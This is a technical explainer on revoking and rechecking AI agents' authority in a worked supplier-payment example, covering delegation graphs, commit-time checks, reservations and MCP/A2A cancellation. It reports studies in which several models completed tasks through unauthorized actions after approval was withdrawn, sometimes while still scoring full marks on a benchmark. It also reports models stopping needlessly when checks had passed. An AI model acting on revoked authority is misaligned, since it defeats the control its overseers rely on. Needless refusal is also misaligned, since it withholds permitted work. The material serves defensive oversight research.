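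Bucci and colleagues say most systems carry on when they cannot complete a check. They argue that a service should instead refuse the request by default, and that designers should justify any exception, such as emergency access. Refusing is better for supplier payments, since a late payment usually costs less than a wrong one.

Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and more annoying to use "without eliminating risks". It gives this as a reason for building pushed signals, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the outage example supports the same conclusion. The manager's company could sensibly combine pushed signals, for speed, with five-minute tokens, in case a signal gets lost. The assistant would then usually keep unwanted access for only seconds, and for five minutes at worst.

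Even a check on every call leaves a small gap. Bucci and colleagues point out that a request and a revocation can always be in transit at the same time, so a payment may pass its check just before the manager revokes access and go out just after.

### Authority that the assistant has already passed on

So far only the assistant has held a credential. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent that delegated to it changes plans. How hard it is to stop the delegated agent depends on how it got its authority.

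If the sub-agent got its token by exchange, the authorization server issued that token and can cancel it, provided the company has built the link to the assistant's token that the exchange standard leaves out. The server also needs a rule that a derived token can't outlast the one it came from. Without that rule, an assistant whose own token expires at 10:40 could get an hour-long token for the sub-agent at 9:59. If the payment service checks tokens locally, the sub-agent could use its token until 10:59, 19 minutes after the assistant's expires.

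Macaroons and similar tokens are harder to track, because an agent can narrow a token's permissions and pass it on without telling the issuer. Revoking them is still simple if one finance system checks them. Every macaroon the assistant made from "grant 17" carries that identifier, so the system can reject them all at once.

Revoking just one branch, such as cutting off the sub-agent but keeping the assistant running, is hard because the finance system has no list of the narrowed tokens. The company could tell each agent to add a numbered restriction before it passes a token on, and have the finance system refuse any token with a withdrawn number. But a hijacked agent could leave the number out, and only an expiry time already in its own token would then limit the copies it made. South describes the general problem of sending a revocation down a chain of offline tokens as largely unsolved.

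Authority can also pass to another organisation, where the company controls neither the authorization server nor the services. For example, the identity vendor Okta reports that attackers who stole tokens from the sales agent Drift copied customers' data from 8 to 17 August 2025. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but customers such as Cloudflare did not hear until 23 August. Each customer had been checking Drift's tokens separately, with no shared warning.

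Okta, which sells products meant to coordinate revocation, says that the organisations lacked a protocol for passing on the revocation. Shared Signals could in principle carry such a message, so adoption is at least part of the problem. Two organisations must set up the channel and agree what each message means before anything goes wrong. Okta concedes that its own product for agents' access currently works only within a single identity provider's systems.

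The attackers also found 104 API tokens in Cloudflare's support records. Cancelling Drift's access would not cancel those tokens. If an agent can read passwords or keys, the company has to replace them separately after a compromise.

### Keeping a shared sub-agent running

A *cascade* cuts off the revoked agent and every agent below it. This works well when each agent gets its authority from exactly one parent, but companies share agents, so a cascade also cuts off agents that still have valid authority from another parent.

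Suppose the sub-agent that checks bank details also works for a purchasing agent in another department. It passes some of its work to a lookup agent that searches a public register of companies. The delegations look like this:

- the company → the assistant → the sub-agent → the lookup agent
- the company → the purchasing agent → the sub-agent → the lookup agent

When the manager revokes the assistant's grant, a cascade stops the assistant, the sub-agent and the lookup agent. The purchasing department therefore loses its bank checks, even though nobody there revoked anything.

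Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking a single arrow in this diagram instead of everything below it. Let G be the full set of arrows and reach(G) be the set of agents that the company can reach by following them. If the manager removes an arrow e, the agents that should lose authority are

reach(G) minus reach(G without e).

Before the revocation, the company can reach all four agents. After the arrow to the assistant is removed, the company can still reach the purchasing agent, the sub-agent and the lookup agent, so only the assistant loses its authority.

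The same formula identifies an agent that a cascade might miss. Suppose there is no purchasing agent, and the lookup agent belongs to an outside credit-checking firm. If the company's cascade covers only its own records, it stops the assistant and the sub-agent but leaves the lookup agent running. The formula still identifies the lookup agent, because no path to it remains.

When several revocations happen at once, the system must calculate their effects together. Suppose both departments revoke their authority at the same time. If the system checks each revocation separately against the original diagram, it finds each time that the sub-agent still has another parent, so the sub-agent keeps running with no parent left. Liu and colleagues tested this on random diagrams with nearly 40,000 sets of revocations. Handling the revocations separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

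The main test used workflows built in LangGraph, with 25 combinations of workflow and input run 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent. Across 1,960 replayed withdrawals, an ordinary cascade gave the right answer in 35.7% and a cascade limited to one organisation in 49.0%. The limited cascade failed in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organisation. In 320 withdrawals that left a shared agent with another parent, the ordinary cascade always stopped the agent, while VERA always kept it running.

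VERA scores perfectly because the authors define the right answer as whatever the formula gives. The failures of the simpler rules are more informative, but the authors designed the workflows, so the percentages don't show how often real companies would have this problem. They also extracted 47 workflow diagrams from 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 of the diagrams had a step with several parents. This only hints that shared agents are common, because the diagrams show how control moves between steps, not who delegated authority to whom.

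Another organisation can check VERA's answer without access to a central server. The parent's organisation signs each delegation, and the receiving agent's organisation signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted. Anyone who claims that the sub-agent has lost all its authority must produce that list, so they cannot hide the purchasing agent's delegation. With 2,000 agents, checking the proof took a median of 0.46 seconds. A service runs this check when a revocation arrives, not on every action.

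VERA does not deliver revocation notices or protect against an organisation that signs false records. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for delayed notices by multiplying the rate of actions by the sum of the credential's lifetime and the delivery time. With five-minute tokens and notices that take 30 seconds to arrive, the invented assistant's budget would be 66 actions. The formula also assumes that one valid parent is enough to keep an agent authorised. A policy that requires two departments to approve an agent needs a different calculation.

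If the sub-agent is kept running, it may still have the manager's unfinished bank checks on its list, and it still has purchasing's permission to look up bank details. It could then finish her checks with purchasing's authority if it can use either department's permission for any job. To prevent this, each request should carry the credential for its job, and the supplier records system should reject any request whose credential came from her grant.

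### The history needed for the right answer

VERA needs the full diagram of delegations. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simpler record, such as a table of which agents currently have access, is not enough.

In one situation, a company authorizes an assistant, and the assistant authorizes a sub-agent. In another, the company has also authorized the sub-agent directly. Both agents have access in both situations, so the access tables are identical. But when the company revokes the assistant's grant, the sub-agent should keep its access, and an export it had scheduled should go ahead, only if the company also authorized it directly.

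The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. If N agents form a chain in which each authorizes the next, N(N−1)/2 further grants could skip over part of the chain. None of them changes who has access today, but any one could determine who keeps access after a later revocation. An exact record therefore needs at least one bit for each of these grants. For 100 agents and one kind of permission, that is 4,950 bits, compared with 100 bits for a list of who has access.

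Even the larger figure is only about 600 bytes, which an ordinary database can easily store. The company only has to keep the information. If it allows each agent only one parent, the record is smaller but has no place for the purchasing department's separate grant to the sub-agent.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models can work with this history. They wrote pairs of cases with the same current permissions, the same later revocation and the same question, but opposite correct answers. A model solved a pair only if it got both cases right. Four open models that saw a short extract of the events solved 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 pairs. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted source, they solved 16, 16, 16 and 15. The second result shows only that the models can use a decision someone else has made.

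GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when given the complete history and none when given only short summaries. The two summaries in each pair were identical and lacked the information any model would need to tell the cases apart, so the failures with summaries aren't evidence of poor reasoning.

In another test, closer to how agents work in practice, two of the open models, Qwen and Gemma, received events in batches and kept their own notes. After a further revocation, they had to answer from those notes. Qwen solved 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma solved 61. When they received an exact record of the grants instead of their notes, Qwen solved 94 and Gemma 88. The exact record fitted within the same length limit, so lack of space does not explain the difference.

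In the last test, Qwen proposed actions. In one set of 128 cases the system carried out whatever the model proposed, and in another a separate program first checked each proposal against the true record. Qwen proposed eight unauthorized actions in each set. The system carried out all eight without the check and none with it.

These are small tests with invented cases, and the authors ran the open models only once on each. They still support a rule that the proof makes hard to avoid: the company should keep the history of grants in a database that the authorization server controls, rather than rely on an agent's summary of who authorized it.

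### What the standards still lack

In the OpenID Foundation's white paper, South names three efforts that could help a revocation reach more services: Shared Signals, the foundation's IPSIE working group, and OpenID Provider Commands. The IPSIE group is writing common rules for companies on matters such as ending sessions reliably. OpenID Provider Commands lets an identity provider instruct a service directly. Its "Unauthorize" command, for example, ends the sessions of a particular user account, which is again broader than withdrawing one agent's grant. Even if services adopt all three, the company still needs its own record of which agents passed authority to which others.

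South also distinguishes revocation from *de-provisioning*, which removes an agent's identity and all its permissions from every connected system. After a compromise, revoking the agent's current credentials may leave its registration and trust relationships in place for an attacker to use later.

At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, the work on agents consists largely of early drafts. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. The drafts overlap a good deal:

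- Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to apply existing standards to agents and define no new protocol. The authors include employees of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. Their June version expires on 3 December 2026.
- *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes "real-time cascading revocation" by combining existing mechanisms. A company that adopts it should find out what the cascade does to shared agents.
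- Kumar (2026) covers narrowing authority through token exchange and replacing refresh tokens regularly, but leaves the delivery of events to other specifications.
- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, would add a verifiable record of every handover to the token. That record could help a company find the agents affected by a revocation. The first version of the draft had an expiry date of 18 September 2026.
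- *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover agents that work across organisations and pass on authority more than once.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about existing standards. In *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, they find "fundamental mismatches" between OAuth and the ways people want to use agents, and they hope their list of these mismatches will guide new extensions. None of these drafts is a finished standard. For now, the company can build on RFC 7009 and RFC 7662, and on Shared Signals where its vendors support it, but it has to design its own way to track delegated authority.

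### Checking that revocation is complete

The company can find most of these gaps by revoking a test assistant's credentials before it trusts a real one. The test covers only credentials, not actions that are already approved and waiting in a queue, such as the trading order Shajari (2026) uses as an example in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*.

1. Have the test assistant use its old refresh token. The authorization server should refuse it. Then have the assistant start a new sign-in, and confirm that the server doesn't quietly restore the old grant.
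2. Keep presenting the old access token to every service in its scope, using a harmless request, and write down when each service first refuses it. The slowest service sets the real revocation time. A success message from the authorization server doesn't count as evidence.
3. Have the assistant exchange tokens just before and during the revocation. Every derived token should stop working within the same limit.
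4. Narrow a macaroon several times, pass it to another agent, and confirm that the finance system refuses every version of it once the company revokes the original grant.
5. Ask each outside organisation to run the same test and report the time of its first refusal. If it cannot, assume that its access lasts until the token expires.
6. Give a shared sub-agent work from both departments and revoke one of them. It should finish the purchasing department's job and fail on the manager's. Then revoke both at once and confirm that it stops.
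7. Block the pushed signals and repeat the test, then take the authorization server offline. The services should refuse the old token within the limit that the company has chosen, even though no news reaches them.
8. List every password and key that the assistant could read, and practise replacing them.
9. Have someone other than the manager carry out the revocation. Bucci and colleagues warn that most systems assume the person behind a grant is available to withdraw it, and she may be on a plane at 10:00.

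## Checking authority at the moment an action takes effect

Even if the company closes these gaps and the payment service stops accepting the assistant's token seconds after the manager revokes it at 10:00, the three supplier payments could still go out. This would happen if the service checked the token when each payment entered its queue at 9:55, then relied on that check to send the payments at 10:05.

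Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. The bug is old, but agents leave more time for it to occur. An agent may read an approval, spend several minutes planning, wait for a sub-agent, and only then send the request. Zhou and Zhang define an *approval* as express agreement by a user or an appointed reviewer to a sensitive operation or a wider grant. They warn that checking the call that started the work doesn't establish whether its delayed effects are still allowed.

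Popular agent tools don't fully recheck an approval before acting on it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that LangChain, a toolkit for agents, and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, run an action once a person has approved it, without rereading the approval policy or anything outside the agent that may have changed. OpenAI's toolkit checks that the call's arguments match the approved ones, and Claude Code rechecks where a file path leads when it opens the file, but each check covers only one way an approval can go wrong.

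The remedy is to check authority at the *commit point*, the last moment when a service can withhold an action. For the queued payments, that is when the service sends each one, not when it accepts them into the queue.

### Five conditions, checked in the same step as the write

Santos-Grueiro calls the rule *commit-time authorization*. Before a payment to Northfield goes out, the payment service would have to establish five things:

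| Condition | What it means for the payment | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| A live grant | The manager's approval of this payment is still in force | The approval service |
| Current facts | The invoice and Northfield's bank details are the same as when she approved | The supplier records |
| Completed dependencies | The sub-agent has finished checking the bank details | The software that coordinates the agents |
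| A binding to the exact action | The amount and account in the request are the ones she approved | The payment service |
| A permitted path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this run of the assistant | The software that coordinates the agents |

The check and the payment must be *atomic*, meaning no other change can come between them. A database can do this with a lock or a conditional write, such as "record this payment only if approval 3 is still live". The payment then fails if the manager's revocation reaches the database first, but a revocation that arrives after the payment can't stop it.

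Many web services already offer conditional writes, which change a record only if it is still at the version the client last saw. This protects against someone editing an invoice in the meantime, but not against a revoked approval, because revoking an approval doesn't change the invoice.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measured what happens when a service checks only some of the conditions. A program generated 4,403 situations in which something relevant had changed between the decision and the action. A service that checked only beforehand let every invalid action through. One that compared only the action with the approved one let through 61%, and one that compared only the authority and its surrounding state let through 39%. Checking both stopped every invalid action and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Shu designed both the system and the kinds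 of change, so these rates don't predict how often such failures would occur elsewhere.

Santos-Grueiro compared where to place the check, using three small services that handled web accounts, support tickets and published work. Half of the 24 cases were authorized. With no check, all 12 unauthorized actions went through. Rechecking the resource just before the write still let nine of them through. A full check inside the write stopped all 12. Every approach allowed the authorized actions.

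The full check worked equally well in the service's own code and with CommitGate, the program Santos-Grueiro wrote for this purpose, so a company doesn't need CommitGate to get the same protection. However, several services can share CommitGate's checking code, and when it refuses an action, it reports which piece of evidence is missing.

### When valid evidence adds up to no approval

A service can check every condition and still approve something that nobody has approved. Here is Santos-Grueiro's example, with an invoice in place of a support ticket:

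1. The invoice is at version 7, and the manager gives approval 3.
2. Northfield corrects the invoice, which becomes version 8.
3. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8, then changes her mind and revokes it. She forgets about approval 3.

| | Is the grant live? | Is it for the current invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it is for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, she revoked it | Yes, it is for version 8 |

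Suppose the payment service checks the two columns separately. It finds a live grant from approval 3 and evidence from approval 4 that matches the current invoice. Both checks pass without anyone forging anything, so the service pays version 8, even though the manager has no approval in force for that version.

The service needs to establish that a single approval meets every condition (∃ approval, ∀ condition). It has established only that each condition is met by some approval (∀ condition, ∃ approval), which may be a different approval for each condition.

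To prevent this, each piece of evidence can carry the identifier of the approval it belongs to, so the service can reject a mixture. Alternatively, the grant can name the invoice version. When Santos-Grueiro tested a LangChain integration, a mixed approval got through only when the identifier check was removed. The test used constructed cases, and the paper contains no example of mixed evidence from a real product.

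Under the correct rule, if two managers separately approve version 8 and one withdraws, the payment can still go ahead under the other's approval. The service must recheck all the approvals when it writes the payment, because the one that passed an earlier check may have been withdrawn. A company that wants both managers to agree must require both approvals.

A check can also be too strict. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, an approval lapsed whenever anything in the ticket changed. All five models sent two approved changes together, and the first change invalidated the approval for the second. Refusing the second change was correct under the stated policy, but hardly what a user would want. It is better to tie an approval to the facts that matter, such as the amount and the bank account. An early version of Shu's system, BSC-R, had a similar problem. It refused valid actions because another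 program had recreated an equivalent authorization under a new identifier.

### Carrying an approval to another service

The payment service can check everything in one step if the approvals are in its own database. But if a separate service keeps the approvals, no single lock covers both. Santos-Grueiro bridges the gap with a *reservation*, a short-lived permission for one exact action:

1. The approval service checks the manager's approval and issues a reservation. It names the payment, the invoice version and an expiry time, and includes a number that works only once.
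2. The payment service checks that the reservation matches the payment, that it has not expired, that the invoice is still at the named version, and that nobody has used the number.
3. In the same transaction, the payment service records the payment and marks the number as used.

The reservation remains valid even if the manager revokes her approval after step 1. It has a fixed lifetime, τ, but either service's clock can be wrong by up to ε. If the approval service's clock is ε ahead, the service sets the expiry time ε too late, and if the payment service's clock is ε behind, that service accepts the reservation for another ε after that. The payment can therefore happen up to τ + 2ε after the approval service issued the reservation. With a ten-second lifetime and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, the limit is 10.2 seconds. If the manager revokes her approval one second after step 1,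 the payment can still go out up to 9.2 seconds later.

To stop it at once, the payment service would have to coordinate with the approval service during the write, or the reservation itself would have to be revocable. A rival system, CONTINUITY, does recheck for revocation when an agent uses its permit, but in Santos-Grueiro's tests it accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had reached version 8.

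Santos-Grueiro also ran 300 tests with separate approval and ticket services. When someone revoked the approval after the last ordinary check but before the write, only the reservation design refused the change. But in all these tests, the revocation came before the approval service issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested revocation during a reservation's lifetime only with a simulated clock. In that simulation, the reservation stayed usable until it expired, as the formula predicts.

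A short lifetime limits the damage, but the reservation may expire before the agent can use it. In one test on cloud machines, 16 workers changed separate records. About 96% of their changes succeeded with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and almost all did with 300 milliseconds. On a desktop computer where all 16 workers shared one client program, almost none succeeded with the 100-millisecond lifetime, because the program typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation. A company should measure this delay in its own system before choosing a lifetime. When all 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded whatever the lifetime, because its change made the others' version number out of date.

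CommitGate's initial authorization check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average than that of a simpler program using the same evidence and reservations. This difference is only part of the time that checking at the commit point takes. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. A company that currently makes no such check should expect to add more than a fraction of a millisecond, but still very little compared with the time a model takes to answer.

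### How agents respond when their authority changes

A check at the service might matter less if agents reliably stopped when they lost their authority. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 invented tasks and five models. The instructions told each agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through the task, the experiment withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent then received a factual notice, a tool for checking the status, or neither.

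Each model faced two changes per task, so each had 36 runs for each kind of signal. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent completing the task through an unauthorized action. The service did not check authority in these runs.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool only | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
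| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The first column makes the models look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered it with its ordinary tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed eight tasks without authority, Sonnet nine, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable completed the task without authority in six of the 11 cases where it answered.

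Notices helped every model. Qwen still failed 15 times, but in 12 of those cases it had sent the final change together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive, so its failures are weak evidence about whether it would have obeyed one. The status tool helped much less, except with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other models seldom used it. Developers should therefore send an agent notices instead of relying on it to check.

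Fable's numbers are harder to interpret because Anthropic's service refused 107 of its 288 runs in the whole study under a rule about cybersecurity, and refused some tasks far more often than others. The table covers only the runs that the service answered. The study also ran each task only once per condition, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact rates. To check that the notice itself made the difference, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs in which a model had behaved identically until the change. Unauthorized completions fell for every model, for instance from 29 to none in Sonnet's 34 pairs.

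Models can also be too cautious. In another experiment, they saw the result of a validity check and had to go ahead or stop. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in only four of the 215 cases where the check had failed, but it stopped in all 54 cases where nothing was wrong. Sonnet never went ahead after a failed check, but it stopped in 32 of those 54 cases. Qwen went ahead almost every time, whatever the check showed.

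Ordinary benchmarks can miss when an agent acts after its permission has been revoked. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, scores an agent by comparing the final database with the expected one. In three τ-bench tasks, Santos-Grueiro revoked the customer's permission just before the agent's first change. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma still made the changes every time and received full marks.

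### Publishing code after losing approval

Even an agent that obeys every notice can't respond to a revocation that arrives after it has sent its request. Santos-Grueiro used OpenHands to test whether the service could stop the action instead. Agents fixed two historical bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, then tested their code and published it to a production repository. In some runs, Santos-Grueiro revoked the approval for production after the agent had read it, without telling the agent.

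When the release service checked only that the repository had not changed, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published without a valid approval in all 12 of these runs. When it also checked the approval in the same transaction, none of their 12 attempts reached production. All 12 publications with a valid approval went through. These results follow directly from what the service checked, so they mainly confirm that the check worked in a realistic coding task and are weaker evidence about the models. All the code these models published passed its tests, including the code they had no authority to publish.

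The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. Their instructions said that if they lost approval for production, they could publish to a staging area, for which they had separate approval. They published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing anything, so their runs provide little evidence.

Agents did not always recover this well in the 18 invented tasks. When the service checked authority, 42 of the runs with a change still had a legitimate way to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable found it in all 29 that it answered. A refusal is more useful if the service also explains what the agent may do next.

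### Ending a permission with its subtask

In the cases so far, someone had to decide to revoke the agent's authority. An agent can also keep a permission it no longer needs because nobody remembers to withdraw it. Suppose the assistant gets access to the warehouse system to settle one disputed invoice. It may keep that access after the dispute is over, until the whole job ends.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that ties a coding agent's extra permissions to a subtask. When the agent needs another file, it asks for a *handle*, a reference that allows a stated operation on that file. PORTICO issues the handle only if rules written before the task allow it, and cancels it when a trusted event, such as the passing of tests that PORTICO itself runs, shows that the subtask is over. The agent's own claims about whether the subtask is over don't count, so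 an injected instruction can't extend a permission by making the agent say it is still working.

The main comparison used two versions of the system that gave out the same permissions at the same points, but only one cancelled them. When the agent tried to read the file again after the subtask ended, the version that cancelled permissions refused all ten attempts, and the other allowed all ten. In six scripted tests of late writes, the version that cancelled permissions allowed none, and the other allowed all six. Since the versions differed only in cancellation, these results mainly show that cancellation works as designed.

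Agents also finished fewer runs under PORTICO. In one set of coding tasks, they finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed operations. They never went outside the permitted scope under PORTICO, but sometimes did under the list. In another set, they finished 31 of 42 runs with cancellation and all 42 without it. Some permissions ended before the agent had finished using them, and not every agent asked for a new one. The warehouse access should therefore end when someone records the dispute as settled, and there should be a way to reopen it.

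The version of PORTICO that Santos-Grueiro tested handled one request at a time. If several requests run at once, a call may pass its check just before its permission ends, so a system using PORTICO still has to check the handle again at the commit point, immediately before the action takes effect.

### What the check depends on

The guarantee for commit-time authorization rests on three assumptions. The services that issue approvals and report facts must be honest and must not reuse an approval's identifier. The policy must be complete, meaning it lists every fact that the action's authorization depends on. Every protected action must also pass through the check, a property called *complete mediation*. If the assistant could also pay suppliers through the bank's website, even a perfect check at the payment service would not stop those payments.

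Santos-Grueiro proved the guarantee in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the proofs cover a simplified model, not the working software. The two prototypes that use reservations don't fully meet the first assumption. In one, the invoice version would come from what the agent had seen instead of from the record of the approval. The experiments made sure that these two sources agreed, but a real attacker might make them differ.

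It is easy to leave a fact out of the policy. Shu ran a reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's method on 2,560 attacks written by the CONTINUITY team, and 45% of the invalid actions got through. Shu's own BSC-R let through 25%, and CONTINUITY let through none. Santos-Grueiro responds that the reimplementation used a different policy and final check, and that the attacks also broke rules about where data came from and how programs had transformed it. Shu likewise attributes BSC-R's failures to conditions it didn't check. The results illustrate the risk of incomplete policies, but they are a poor basis for ranking the three systems because CONTINUITY's own designers wrote the attacks.

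Complete mediation is just as hard to confirm. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that controls what agents can do through outside services. The paper lists 39 items to check in the test setup, and all of them passed or did not apply. But the system can check only the routes on the list, so it would not detect one that someone forgot to include.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the check shows only that someone authorized an action, not that it is wise. If the manager has given standing approval for any payment from the company's account, the attacker's payment at 9:50 can meet all five conditions.

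### When the payment provider does not answer

Suppose the payment service sends an order to an outside provider such as Stripe, and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The provider may or may not have made the payment. If the assistant tries again, it might pay Northfield twice on one approval. If it gives up, Northfield might never get its money.

Tong and colleagues designed their system for this situation. Immediately before sending a request, it rechecks the approval, the exact request and the relevant state at the provider. It treats the approval as in use until the outcome is known. It can resend the request if the provider detects repeats and doesn't carry them out twice. It allows a replacement request only after the provider confirms that the first had no effect and never will.

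When the system was tested in Stripe's test mode, where no money moves, all 210 trials of ordinary, repeated and conflicting requests gave the expected result. In 30 further trials, Stripe cancelled the first payment, refused a late attempt to confirm it, and accepted one replacement. Ten tests with the email service Resend produced no duplicates, but Resend keeps a record of past requests for only 24 hours, so the protection ends then. If a provider offers no such features, the system leaves an uncertain payment unresolved until someone investigates.

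Tong and colleagues also gave an attacker full control over what the agent requested. All 44 attacks succeeded without their system and none succeeded with it, while all 44 legitimate requests went through. But they took the system's correct list of permitted actions from the benchmark's own solutions, whereas a company would have to write that list itself.

Such an exact list also blocked a lot of useful work. On 48 harmless tasks, the number completed fell from 41 to 20 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 42 to 25 with Qwen3 Max. Most of the additional failures occurred because agents called a permitted function with slightly different details. In a later run, a looser list that allowed three uses of each type of action raised completions from 12 to 22 with DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 with Qwen, and no attacks succeeded. The system added a median of 3.9 seconds to each request. Much of that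 delay may come from its unoptimised design, but for now the system suits supplier payments better than actions that users wait for.

This system and the one in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) must decide when it is too late to revoke an action. Neither can generally put its own records and an outside provider's action into a single transaction, so each records that a request is about to go out before sending it. If the manager revokes her approval before that record exists, the payment doesn't go out. Revoking it later stops the system from creating further authority, but the system can't call back the request. A similar limit applies to work that an agent has already scheduled inside the company. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), cutting off the original grant does not stop such work until the service that would run it installs a *fence*, a rule that refuses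 every later action relying on that grant.

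## Stopping work already under way and confirming that it has stopped

By 10:00 the assistant's work is spread across several systems. Three payments are waiting in the payment service's queue, the sub-agent is partway through a bank check, and the assistant has sent it a request for another check that has not arrived yet. If the manager closes the assistant's program, the queue and the sub-agent will keep running because they are on other machines. To stop everything, the company has to reach each system that holds some of the work and confirm that the work there has stopped.

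### What a stop request can achieve in each phase

The effect a stop request can have depends on how far the task has progressed. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, discusses the phases of a task. The table applies them to one payment to Northfield.

| Phase | Where the payment is | What a stop request can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The assistant has decided to pay but has not sent the request | Prevent the payment, because the company's own software can discard it |
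| Accepted | The payment service has put it in a queue | Prevent it if the service removes or blocks the queued payment |
| Executing | The service is preparing the order and may have asked other systems to do part of the work | Prevent it if every system involved stops in time |
| Committing | The service is sending the order to the bank | Prevent it only if the request arrives before the commit point |
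| Committed | The order has gone | Nothing, although a new action may make up for it |

The three payments at 10:00 are in the accepted phase, so closing the assistant's program does not affect them, but the payment service can still block all three.

Anduril, a defence technology company, builds the phases into its task manager's interface. If the task manager has not yet sent a task to an agent, a cancel request ends the task immediately. Once an agent has the task, the agent decides whether it can stop. It must then either mark the task as cancelled or reject the request and explain why. The caller should therefore get a definite answer, which the two main agent protocols do not require.

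### What cancellation means in MCP and A2A

MCP has separate rules for ordinary requests, where the client waits for a reply, and for *tasks*, which the server runs in the background.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client connected over the web cancels an ordinary request by closing the connection that would carry the reply. A client running on the same machine as the server sends a notice that identifies the request. The server should then stop, but it may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. The server should not reply to a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any reply that arrives anyway.

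These rules work well for a search whose results nobody needs any more. But if the assistant cancels a payment request, the company can't tell whether the payment went through, just as when a provider's connection fails. A timeout has the same effect, because a client that has waited too long should also cancel the request and stop waiting. Either way, the company has to look up the payment in the payment service's records.

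For a background task, the server gives the client a task ID that the client can use to check on or cancel the task. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancel request but says the server is "not obligated to actually stop the work". After a cancel request, the task may still show as working for a while and may end as completed.

After sending the cancel request, the client may delete its record of the task and doesn't have to check it again. A company that wants evidence that the task stopped should keep the task ID and check promptly and repeatedly, because a task can have a time limit, after which the server may mark it as failed and then delete it. A status of "failed" or "not found" is therefore weak evidence that Northfield went unpaid.

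The company also cannot ask the server for a list of the assistant's unfinished tasks. *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that moved tasks into an optional MCP extension, removed the function for listing tasks because many servers cannot tell which tasks belong to which caller. If the assistant kept its task IDs only in memory, closing its program erases them, and the company loses its best means of finding the work.

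A2A, which the assistant uses to give work to the sub-agent, offers a similarly weak guarantee. Zhu and Wang describe its cancel operation as an attempt that may not stop all the underlying work. The agent may also refuse, and the protocol's list of errors, as reproduced by General Intelligence Systems, includes one for a task that can't be cancelled in its current state. According to *Method*, a Google Cloud reference page for one of its A2A services, callers should expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. But the agent may still be acting after the updates stop, and the caller is then less likely to notice.

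Unlike MCP, A2A lets a caller list tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to version 1.0. But the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes the principle that agents can work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work, so the company may never learn from A2A that the sub-agent has passed part of a bank check to the lookup agent.

Neither protocol could easily guarantee much more, because a cancel request may arrive after the commit point. The acknowledgement does not prove that the work has stopped.

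### Why work can finish after the caller has seen the cancellation

Programs often run a slow tool on a *worker thread*, a separate line of execution that lets the rest of the program carry on. Suppose the assistant's payment tool runs on a worker thread while another thread waits for the result:

1. The tool checks whether anyone has cancelled. Nobody has, so it starts to send a payment.
2. The manager cancels. The waiting thread stops waiting, and her screen shows "cancelled".
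3. The tool, which doesn't check again, finishes sending the payment.

With the Ruby software kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool can keep running after the client cancels its request. According to the kit's *Cancellation* page, the client's waiting thread gets a cancellation error, but the kit doesn't forcibly end the tool's code on the server. A long-running tool therefore has to keep checking for a cancellation and exit by itself. Killing the tool's thread would also be risky, because it might die after sending a payment but before recording it.

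With a remote service, the delay can be much longer. The cancel request has to cross the network, and the service may already have copied the job into another queue for a different machine to run later. Cancelling the original job may not remove the copy.

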